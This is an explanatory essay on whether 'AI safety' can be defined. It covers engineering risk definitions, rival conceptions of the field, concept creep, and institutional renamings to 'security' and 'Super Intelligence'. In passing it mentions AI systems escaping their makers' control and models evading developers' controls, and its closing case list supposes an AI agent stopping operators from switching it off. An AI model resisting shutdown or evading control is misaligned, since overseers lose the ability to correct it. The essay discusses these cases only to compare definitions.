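# Can AI safety be defined before the field agrees on its scope?

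## What would it mean to define AI safety?

AI safety is a field of research and policy aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its members do quite different things. Some write theory about how to keep future machines in line with human interests, which they call alignment. Others attack current models to find their weaknesses, study a model's internal workings, test it for dangerous abilities or draft rules for governments. Governments have founded AI safety institutes and held AI safety summits, and developers publish safety scores for their models.

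The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that there is no consensus on what makes work count as AI safety. Lawmakers and testers have gone ahead without one. Can they usefully define the term before the field agrees on its scope, meaning which harms, systems and methods count? That depends on what they want to define, and people who argue about "the definition of AI safety" often have different things in mind.

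### Field, system, threshold

One way to define AI safety is to say which research belongs to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this question of scope matters because a discipline's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, and which of them politicians treat as experts.

Others may want to define when a system is safe. That is a claim about a particular product in a particular use, like an engineer's claim that a lift or an insulin pump is safe, and it doesn't directly depend on what the field of AI safety covers. A judge or a test designer needs a still narrower definition, with a threshold precise enough that two people with the same evidence will agree on whether a system meets it.

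People can agree on what AI safety research covers and still disagree about whether a particular system is safe, or the reverse. A chatbot that talks with millions of people, some of them in distress, may occasionally play along with a delusion or fail to point a suicidal user towards help. Even if everyone agreed that research on such replies belongs to AI safety, they would still need to decide whether the chatbot is safe, which could mean weighing some good for most distressed users against serious harm to a few. If everyone agreed instead that the chatbot is unsafe, one researcher could still call fixing it AI safety work while another called it ordinary product quality and reserved the term "AI safety" for work on catastrophes. Neither agreement would provide a numerical measure of the chatbot's safety.

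OpenAI has faced this problem in practice. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how the company writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to ideal and undesired replies for users who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the model. These guides make it possible to count the replies that fall short. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an October 2025 update that drew on more than 170 mental health experts cut such replies by 65 to 80 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, for suicide-related prompts, the share of replies that followed the rules rose from 77 to 91 percent in testing.

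At 91 percent, nine replies in a hundred still break OpenAI's own rules, and counting replies can't settle whether that rate is tolerable when the user is suicidal. If a regulator set the pass mark at 90 percent, the chatbot would pass, but a psychiatrist could still think it unsafe without contradicting anyone. What should be counted can also change. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further updates for risk that emerges gradually, which a reviewer who judges one message at a time could miss.

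Specialists also conflate what makes an AI system safe with what counts as AI safety research. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, note that there is no clear consensus on what makes an AI system safe. They then describe several papers, including Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, as filling this gap by defending a definition of safety and "thereby" marking out which research projects fall under it. The "thereby" is unjustified, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal is about research projects, and a reader could accept all of it and still not know whether any given chatbot is safe.

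### Reporting, stipulating, proposing

People also do different things when they define a word. In *Definition*, Hitchcock distinguishes between reporting a meaning, stipulating one and using a definition to advocate a position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) similarly divides definitions into descriptive, stipulative and explicative ones. Each kind can go wrong in its own way.

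Counterexamples can refute a definition that reports how people already use a term. If someone reports that "AI safety" means research on human extinction, but many people use the term for research on self-driving cars, the report is wrong.

A stipulative definition sets a term's meaning for some purpose. The designers of a labour survey have to decide who counts as "unemployed", and the drafter of a statute has to fix what its key terms mean. Neither needs to claim that everyone else uses the terms this way, so a definition is not wrong just because it differs from ordinary usage. It can still be bad if it does not serve its purpose or if readers keep slipping back into the everyday meaning.

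Other definitions propose a better concept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, which keeps the central uses of a term and sets new rules for the rest. The encyclopedia's example is the foot, which people used as a loose measure until someone could say "let one foot be the present length of that rod". Showing that such a definition departs from earlier usage doesn't refute it, because it is meant to do so. The test is whether the new concept does the old one's job better. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, calls projects "ameliorative" if they begin by asking what the point of having a concept is and which concept would serve it best. Philosophers classify this as conceptual engineering.

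One sentence can do more than one of these things. In Hitchcock's example, someone who defines "marriage" so that same-sex couples can't count as married may be describing how people have used the word and also arguing for a position. Sentences of the form "AI safety is really about X" may also do both. They sound like reports, but evidence about how people use the term often wouldn't change the speaker's mind.

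### What people say and what they count

Reporting how people use a word is difficult even when done honestly, because people do not always apply the word by the rule they would give for it. Haslanger gives an example from her son's school. The district's rule was that any pupil who arrived after the 8:25 bell was tardy. But on Wednesdays her son's teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, and marked anyone who had arrived by then as present, so her son said that no one was ever tardy on Wednesdays.

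The manifest concept is the explicit, public one that people think they are using, which here is the 8:25 rule. The operative concept is the one that guides what they do, and in that classroom it had an exception for Wednesdays. Haslanger does not treat the district's rule as the true meaning and the teacher's as a mistake. Whether to have a category of tardiness at all and where to draw its line are separate questions that observing teachers cannot answer.

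Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the distinction between manifest and operative concepts to AI safety. They think many researchers, if asked, would agree that the field covers all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Yet people in the field often treat work on algorithmic bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it, which makes little sense if the field covers all such research. So the operative concept must be narrower than the manifest one, and there are rival definitions of it.

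The inference is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is also what people say, in definitions in papers and organisations' accounts of their own missions. Records of which grant applications are funded as AI safety work, or which papers AI safety conferences accept, would be better evidence of an operative concept.

### Freedom from unacceptable risk

Engineers have had a standard definition of safety for half a century. Mitcham, in *Risk and Safety*, credits an influential version to William Lowrance's 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk*: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) soon took up the wording. Their *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 edition, *Safety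 aspects*, defines it as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable" and notes that "tolerable" and "acceptable" mean the same. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) uses the 1990 definition and adds "caused by the use of AI".

Adding "AI" to "safety" can change what "safety" means. According to the entry for "safety" in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, the word's meaning can shift in combination with other words, slightly in "product safety" and completely in "workers safety" or "safety belt". Workers are the people protected in "workers safety", whereas AI is the source of the danger in Habli's definition of "AI safety".

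Harm, in the 1990 guide, meant physical injury or damage to health or property; by 2014 ISO and IEC had added damage to the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Many analysts simply multiply the two:

risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

If severity is the number of people killed, multiplying it by probability gives the expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this use of the word "risk" to an American study of nuclear reactor safety from 1975, and describes it as the standard technical meaning in many disciplines today. Multiplying treats a one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred deaths as equal risks, because both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but many people would not. The 2014 guide uses the looser word "combination", so its users can give more weight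 to a rare disaster.

The remaining term, "unacceptable", cannot be measured. The 1990 ISO/IEC guide distinguished evaluating a risk from judging safety. Evaluating a risk means estimating the probability and size of the harm, which is empirical science. Judging safety means deciding whether people should accept the risk, and the answer varies between societies. *Public safety*, a September 1976 editorial in Physics Today, had drawn the same conclusion from Lowrance's newly published book. It said that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether the thing is safe. For the chatbot, psychologists could estimate how often it gives bad advice and how much damage follows, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide for everyone that the damage is acceptable in return for a useful product. Habli adds two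 questions that anyone making the decision has to face: unacceptable to whom, and given what else? The user in crisis bears most of the risk, while other users and the company get much of the benefit.

The division of labour is messier than the 1990 guide made it. Habli denies that risk is an objective truth that can simply be calculated, since the estimate depends on uncertain matters such as the quality of the training data and how people will use the product. Estimating risk is harder still for a general-purpose model. Its developers often avoid naming a specific purpose or context, and the businesses that deploy it often cannot estimate the likelihood of harm with much accuracy because they have no access to the model or its data. Critics of risk assessment have also long complained that "hidden" values in the supposedly scientific half make people too ready to accept risk.

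The formula itself has drawn objections. In an engineering ethics textbook that Mitcham cites, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger required that the judgment of acceptability rest on adequate knowledge, so a risk that people accept in ignorance does not count as safe. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Mitcham also cites, rejected the whole approach. Winner argued that safety campaigners used to aim at getting rid of particular hazards, and that talk of acceptable risk turns that goal into endless weighing and comparing. A simpler objection is that acceptability depends partly on benefits, while safety does not seem to. A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably accept a drug that will probably do harm, but hardly anyone would call the drug safe.

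These are fair points, especially the last one, but the formula has survived them, partly because it leaves so much open. Fearnley and Habli describe it as the dominant definition, above all in industry, though not the only one in use. Two people can both accept "freedom from unacceptable risk" and disagree about every chatbot on the market. The standards bodies seem to know this. In the 2014 guide, ISO/IEC tied tolerable risk to "the current values of society" and told drafters that the tolerable level needs review as technology and knowledge develop. It also advised them to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where the words add nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because people tend to hear "safety" as a promise of no risk.

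### Clear to each, shared by few

People can disagree about what a word covers even when each of them uses it with a clear meaning. In Haslanger's example of a school, a pupil who arrives at 8:40 on a Wednesday is tardy by the district's rule and on time by the teacher's. Both rules are clear, but the school has no shared rule. "AI safety" could be in the same position, with one group using it to mean all harm from AI, another using it to mean catastrophe, and each able to sort research projects by its own definition. To show that the term had no meaning, a critic would need to find users who could not apply it consistently even by their own standard. The lack of a shared definition still causes problems, because someone who reads the undefined term in a statute has to guess which definition the drafter had in mind.

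People can also agree on what a term means without writing down a definition. In April 1987 the journal *Science* ran six articles on health risk assessment. Lowrance noticed in *Taking Chances on Risk Assessment* that none of them carefully defined the term. All six still used it to mean structured estimation of the probability and severity of harm.

### Which comes first

On the definition-first view, people should agree on a definition of AI safety before doing research and writing rules, and should use it to guide both. The main premise comes from Habli, who says that progress on AI safety will probably be neither fast nor lasting until people share an idea of what safe use of AI means.

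On the practice-first view, a good definition can only come from building, testing and regulating systems and learning from their failures. This general version of the view is a reconstruction, but it fits a history that Fearnley and Habli report. They write that the safety-science meaning of "safety" grew out of discussions among customers, regulators, user groups, insurers, professional societies and standards organisations.

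## How did the term come to cover so many different things?

Before governments took an interest, "AI safety" was mostly a term used by a small community. David Krueger, an insider who later became a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, recounts its early history in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. In Krueger's account, people who feared that AI could cause human extinction adopted the term around 2015 to make that fear look respectable by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems, such as how to keep self-driving cars from crashing.

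Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning. Throughout, the paper uses an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. People can want this fault fixed without believing that AI threatens human extinction. But it is a small version of what those worried about extinction feared, a machine that pursues its goal and harms whatever its designers forgot to mention.

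Krueger is guessing at other people's motives here and offers no documents as evidence, but later events fit the guess. The wider term caught on, and it no longer distinguished the people who worked on extinction. Some switched to "existential safety". When Krueger joined the UK institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, accepted the label "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety researcher". Other people divided the field into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Short-term safety included both self-driving cars and AI ethics (work on fairness, accountability and transparency), though the two groups had almost nothing to do with each other. Krueger disliked the division because "long-term" implied that extinction was far off.

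Around the same time, others in the community began to use "AI alignment" for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the popular name for technical work on existential risk. Since then, many people have returned to "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety. One researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

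### Governments take up the term

In 2023 the UK government put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and planned an international summit on AI safety. That July, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the field's technical agenda inadequate (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They asked for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. They noted that the big AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

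They also wanted work on making AI "safe" to protect democracy, justice and human rights. They argued that these values suffer when nobody keeps digital technology in check, because people then use it to gain money and power.

The summit met that November. Fearnley and Habli report that its discussion paper sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and listed bias and disrupted labour markets among the societal harms. On 1 November the US vice president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech timed to coincide with the summit. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) quotes her call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes another line, in which Harris asked whether it isn't existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit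 deepfakes.

Chen has a plausible explanation for why politicians liked the broad version. They need a shared idea to hold interest groups together, and "safe AI" gave them one. President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the speech, covered housing, work and education as well as technical rules for the most advanced models. Wang describes safety as a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different communities to cooperate on without agreeing on exactly what it means. If that is right, a precise definition in 2023 might have driven some members out of the coalition.

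Chen was unhappy with the bargain on behalf of the people it was supposed to include. Once surveillance and the declining power of workers become "safety" problems, officials can respond with audits and reporting requirements without changing the business model. Chen's precedent is the Truman administration, which promoted racial equality as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, the government ended up modernising police bureaucracy instead of ending the violence.

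### "Pretty much all values under the sun"

John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that governments at the summit had stretched the meaning of safety too far in their joint declaration. In remarks that Fearnley and Habli quote, he said it now went beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to include human rights and the UN's development goals, which he summed up as "pretty much all values under the sun".

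Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, made a harsher complaint to Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. Yudkowsky argued that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects, so they need different names. Yudkowsky also guessed that most people who work on AI bias scorn extinction risk and were broadening every term for work to prevent it "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

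The point about names is reasonable no matter who broadens the term. The point about motive rests only on Yudkowsky's impression, and Krueger's history counts against it. In that history, the extinction camp was the first to broaden the term, about eight years earlier and for its own purposes.

Nelson, by contrast, told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always worked with a broad definition, and that the UK had narrowed it to technical questions about future systems. That is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's own early account of its work, also quoted by Fearnley and Habli, which included manipulation, influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. Nelson and Tasioulas disagreed about whether the term had narrowed or broadened, though both were talking about the same few days in November 2023.

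Albergotti himself objected on practical grounds, comparing AI safety to the work of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm and isn't also expected to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Someone who attended a March 2024 meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI feared that conservatives would hear "safety" as "woke AI" if it came to include content moderation.

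### From safety to security

Krueger thinks this is more or less what happened. Developers had made racial and gender bias an early target when they tried to make language models safe. The Trump administration and technology interests then used AI safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction as well. Some people in the field responded by calling their work "AI security".

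The UK government made the same switch on 14 February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, notes that the initials stayed the same while the stated emphasis moved to national security and criminal misuse. At a summit in Paris that month, the US and the UK declined to sign a declaration calling for "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. US Vice President JD Vance said there that pro-growth policies should take priority over safety regulation.

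It wasn't clear how much the work itself would change. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that a narrower definition would probably leave out bias, but one specialist said that the UK's work on stopping models from producing child sexual abuse material seemed to be continuing. "Security" isn't much more precise either. The experts Axios consulted agreed that AI security means protecting models from hacks, data theft and poisoned training data, but a government worried about national security and crime also has to consider what people might do with a model that nobody has hacked.

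The American institute dropped "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it had dropped "AI" too and was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny office that had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The headline still used "center for AI safety", presumably because readers would not otherwise know what the office was for.

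On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order introducing the term "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as a replacement for "Artificial Intelligence". According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, agencies must use the new term in everything except statutory documents. Technologists use "superintelligence" for an intellect that surpasses the best human minds, but the order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set. This includes software that scores loan applications. An official who applied the rule to "AI safety" would write "Super Intelligence safety". Yudkowsky would take that to mean the extinction problem,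 but under the order's definition it would also include fair lending by banks.

The order may not settle the terminology even within the government, since it also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Governor Gavin Newsom has told California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep the term too, except for models at or near real superintelligence. Federal agencies mostly comply with the order, but Giella found both terms on the same State Department page.

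The US government has used "safety" inconsistently under Trump. Biden's order on AI had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, whereas Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, left out "safe". Yet in September, after alarming reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions where people often expect two sides. Krueger jokes that the ethics people mistake the safety people for accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, while the accelerationists mistake the safety people for ethicists.

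### One Chinese word for both

The UK institute's name change is hard to express in Chinese, because engineers have long used one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. AI safety, AI security, functional safety and cybersecurity all become some kind of *anquan*. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, wants technical writers to distinguish safety from security.

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security partly by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that something in the surroundings may do to the system. A car has a safety problem if limits in its vision software make it miss a pedestrian, even with no broken part and no attacker. It has a security problem if a hacker can take it over remotely.

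A security problem can become a safety problem, which is why Zhao thinks the vocabulary matters. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazard its engineers have identified. An attacker could defeat that argument by installing a software update that changes how the car perceives things. In a Chinese review document, the attack and an overlooked hazard would both be called "*anquan* problems". The reviewers might then recheck the list of hazards without asking how the car verifies that an update is genuine.

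Zhao recommends keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word already familiar from protecting people and institutions, for security. The obvious alternative, *anfang*, makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Laws and standards would keep their official names, so China's Cybersecurity Law would still have *anquan* in its title, and authors would explain the new word when they first use it. Zhao concedes that established usage is the strongest objection to the proposal, and is content to let the new word fall out of use if it doesn't help.

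Zhao distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm and by whether there is an adversary. This is a sensible way to stipulate a meaning, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on the scope of AI safety first. But it won't classify every case, because in AI the two tests can give different answers. When a terrorist gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen, the harm runs outward from the system, as in safety, but there is an adversary, as in security. When a model evades its developers' controls, the system itself is the adversary.

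### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli explain the widening more generally as concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts to do with harm. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of thing, and vertical creep extends it to milder cases. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone less powerful. People later applied the word to adults at work, shunning and online abuse (horizontal creep), and to unintentional or one-off acts (vertical creep).

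Showing that a concept has crept requires a baseline. Fearnley and Habli take theirs from safety science, which defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and they limit that risk to harm to human health, property or the environment. Health here mostly means physical health, but it includes severe psychological injury such as trauma. They give three reasons for using this definition: many writers already treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, industrial standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for cars use the definition, and specialists broadly agree on what it means.

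They find that the term has crept horizontally from this baseline to cover existential risk and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or machine-made propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. It has also crept vertically to cover milder psychological harm, including anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence, and some researchers now want safety tests to cover offensive language and users' emotional wellbeing. Under the old definition, a chatbot would have been unsafe if it drove a user to suicide, but probably not if it left its users a little lonelier.

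Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this breadth to the technology. A nuclear plant had clear boundaries and well-understood ways to fail, so its engineers could work from a short list of harms. A chatbot holds personal conversations with huge numbers of people, some of them vulnerable, and can do kinds of damage that older machines couldn't.

They decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall, but list two benefits. People who assess a system against a broader concept of safety are more likely to notice how technical faults, users and institutions combine to cause harm, and which goals they have to trade off. A broad concept also pushes developers to specify which harms they mean, especially in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on existential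 risk, gave Albergotti similar advice, but as a reason to rely less on the word: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

The main harm from broadening the term is conflict within the field. Some members resent the addition of injustice, as Tasioulas did. Others resent the addition of existential risk because they don't want to be associated with longtermism, a moral outlook that gives great weight to the distant future. AI safety also becomes harder to distinguish from AI ethics and AI governance, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for what. Developers may pass off general improvements in their models as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that the concept stops being useful in practice if everything becomes a safety issue, while a strict return to the old definition could leave out real harms.

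### Creep from where?

Treating engineering safety as the baseline prejudges much of how the term came to broaden. Wang traces the concern with existential risk to cybernetics, the early study of control and communication in machines and animals. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, one of its founders, warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines grew more capable. This worry did not grow out of engineering standards, such as those for brakes and reactors. If Krueger is right, the people who shared it only began calling it "safety" around 2015. For them, the subject was originally extinction, and problems such as preventing car crashes were added later.

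| Starting point | Who starts there | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Fearnley and Habli | Others added injustice, existential risk and milder psychological harm |
| Research on extinction | Krueger | The community added ordinary accidents, and many people later added bias |
| Research and company work on harmful algorithms | Nelson, in Albergotti | The UK removed harms from current systems |

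So nobody can settle the scope of AI safety by appealing to the term's original meaning. A legislator who wants to leave out bias or extinction has to argue that it belongs somewhere else.

Fearnley and Habli have a partial answer. They say in a note that they are also tracking the shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular, and "safety" does cover more in AI than it did in engineering. But this finding is weaker than Haslam's about bullying, because it compares the vocabularies of different communities, whereas Haslam followed one concept over decades. Almost all the definitions they quote as evidence of creep also date from 2020 or later, so they are better evidence that the term is broad than that it has broadened. Counting the ways the same conferences or journals used "safety" each year would be a better test.

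Fearnley and Habli's classification doesn't account for extinction, even on their own baseline. Extinction means that everyone dies, and death is already a primary concern of safety engineers. Neither kind of creep describes an old harm on a vastly larger scale. They reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. Those harms are new in kind, but a researcher who only wants to stop AI from killing people hasn't stretched the engineers' concept.

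The case for concept creep is stronger with injustice, which is an addition if one starts from engineering or extinction, but not if one starts where Nelson does. Milder psychological harm is also a fairly clear addition to the engineers' list. But standards bodies added the environment to that list only after 1990, so anyone who took the 1990 list as the baseline would have to call concern about pollution concept creep.

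## Is it true that nobody knows what AI safety means?

When people say that nobody knows what AI safety means, they may mean that those who use the term don't share a definition. They may also mean that no individual has a clear definition, even for their own use. Or they may mean that nobody can tell whether a given AI system is safe, which might be true even if everyone agreed on the definition.

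Nathan Heath, a decision scientist who attacks OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, writes that "AI safety needs to have shared definitions" but "we're all living on different AI safety planets". Chang, Saade and colleagues at Cisco (2025) also write, in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, that "AI security" and "AI safety" "remain inconsistently defined across researchers, policymakers, and practitioners".

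Fewer people make the claim about individuals. Nerlich (2024) comes close in *AI safety*, a blog post from the week of the Seoul AI summit, which says that politicians talk a lot about AI safety but that it is "rarely understood by them or by lay people like me". Nerlich doesn't say the same of researchers, whose work looks "alien" from outside but who presumably know what they are doing.

The claim about judging systems has made headlines. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, warned that governments and companies were relying on tests "far from ready". Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* goes further and argues that, until it is too late, "no research can ascertain" whether a large language model will misbehave.

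### Definitions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of the field. They defend the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Any kind of harm qualifies, including harm from deliberate misuse, such as terrorism. The definition leaves out some work on AI ethics. If hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant, a project to stop this from happening again is AI safety, but a project to help the applicant understand and challenge the decision may not be, because it aims at justice for someone already harmed.

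On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view in research papers and in organisations' accounts of their own work. One paper they quote describes "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced AI may threaten humanity's survival. Misuse counts if the results would be catastrophic. The choice between "exclusively" and "primarily" matters because someone who says "primarily" can still treat car crashes as a minor part of the field.

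The Engineering Conception defines the field by its methods. Safety engineers identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Under this conception, research that applies these methods to AI is AI safety, whatever harm it addresses. Philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power don't qualify, and neither do proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them.

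Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many people already accept something like the Safety Conception, and they quote several published definitions as evidence. But those definitions differ on whether misuse counts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, was about "unintended and harmful behavior", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also writes of "unintended behavior". Wikipedia's definition covers "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences". If a terrorist gets a chatbot's help with a weapon, that is an AI safety problem under Wikipedia's definition but not under a literal reading of the other two.

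### Definitions of a safe system

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which applies to a system in use. Habli interprets "use" broadly to include the surrounding software and hardware, the people who work with the system and even the politics of its deployment, such as a hospital relying on AI because it is short of staff. The same diagnostic model could therefore be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another. Habli also wants harm to be understood broadly, to include discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions.

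It is less clear whether AI safety includes misuse. Taken literally, Habli's definition includes it, because a criminal who uses AI to hurt someone causes harm by using AI. But Habli explains that safety specialists treat malicious harm as a "security event", and doesn't say whether the same should apply in AI safety.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, make intention part of their definition of AI safety. They call an AI system safe if it avoids "causing unintended harmful outcomes" for people, institutions or the environment. The harm can be physical, psychological or social, and as severe as human extinction. They define AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks. They object to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* because its definition of safety also covers stopping people from using AI "for nefarious purposes".

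Their illustration is a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, which is a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation on the text he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows there was an error. A checksum is useless against an eavesdropper, Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. For Bob to detect Eve's changes, Alice has to attach a code calculated from both the text and a secret key that only she and Bob have. Bob may receive a false message either way, but the remedy depends on whether somebody is trying to deceive him. This is a good reason to keep two sets of tools, but a weaker reason to give each set its own field, since one field can use both.

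In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) uses system safety engineering's definition of safety, which is preventing a system from affecting its environment in undesirable or harmful ways. The environment usually means human lives, nature and valuable assets, though Khlaaf also counts mental injury and discrimination as harms. Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm, which is also one of Zhao's tests.

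Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety. Khlaaf uses "alignment" to mean that a system does what people want, which makes it an ordinary design requirement. For example, a self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would be that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts off another driver to reach the correct lane meets the first requirement but breaks the second. Khlaaf objects that developers who equate safety with alignment can call a product safe because it does what they built it to do, even if that is harmful.

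Cisco's definition makes this equation. For Chang and colleagues, AI safety means helping to ensure that systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". One reply to Khlaaf is that human values include not hurting other road users. Khlaaf answers that systems with well-meant specifications still cause harm that nobody foresaw, so someone has to assess the risks anyway. That shows that alignment isn't enough to make a system safe, but not that alignment research lies outside AI safety. Designing brakes is safety work even though good brakes alone don't make a car safe.

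Nate Soares, who worries about extinction, gives an unusual definition in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022). It applies only to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people can. Following Yudkowsky, Soares calls an AGI "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Bias, depression and car crashes don't count. It is unclear whether a billion deaths would count if a human had told the machine to cause them.

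By the engineers' usual formula, an AGI exactly at the limit would carry an expected toll of at least

0.5 × 1,000,000,000 = 500,000,000 deaths

Soares uses the 50 percent threshold as a step in an argument about how hard alignment is. No regulator would accept that level of risk, and Soares isn't suggesting that one should. Soares thinks that anyone who could get the risk of a really powerful AGI down to 50 percent would have solved most of alignment, and could probably reduce the risk much further without much trouble. A weak AGI could meet the threshold simply because it can't do much, so Soares adds that the AGI must also be able to help end the period in which AI might destroy humanity. One reader replied that safety is "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes", not a property of a single system.

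### Six cases

It's easier to see where these definitions differ by applying them to particular cases. Suppose that:

- hiring software is biased, though nobody meant it to be;
- a chatbot's clumsy replies make a user's depression worse;
- a self-driving car crashes because it misreads the road;
- a user asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon and gets it;
- hackers steal a model's weights, the numbers that training has produced and that anyone needs to run the model;
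- an AI agent stops its operators from switching it off, but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

For definitions of the field, "yes" in the table means that research to prevent the problem belongs to AI safety. For definitions of a safe system, it means that the problem makes the system less safe. Most entries are inferences from the definitions, because their authors did not discuss these exact cases.

| Definition | Biased hiring | Worse depression | Car crash | Biological weapon | Stolen weights | Resisting shutdown |
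|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the project's aim | Yes |
| Catastrophic Conception ("exclusively") | No | No | No | Yes | Only if it could lead to catastrophe | Yes |
| Engineering Conception | Depends on method | Depends on method | Yes, with the usual methods | Depends on method | Depends on method | Depends on method |
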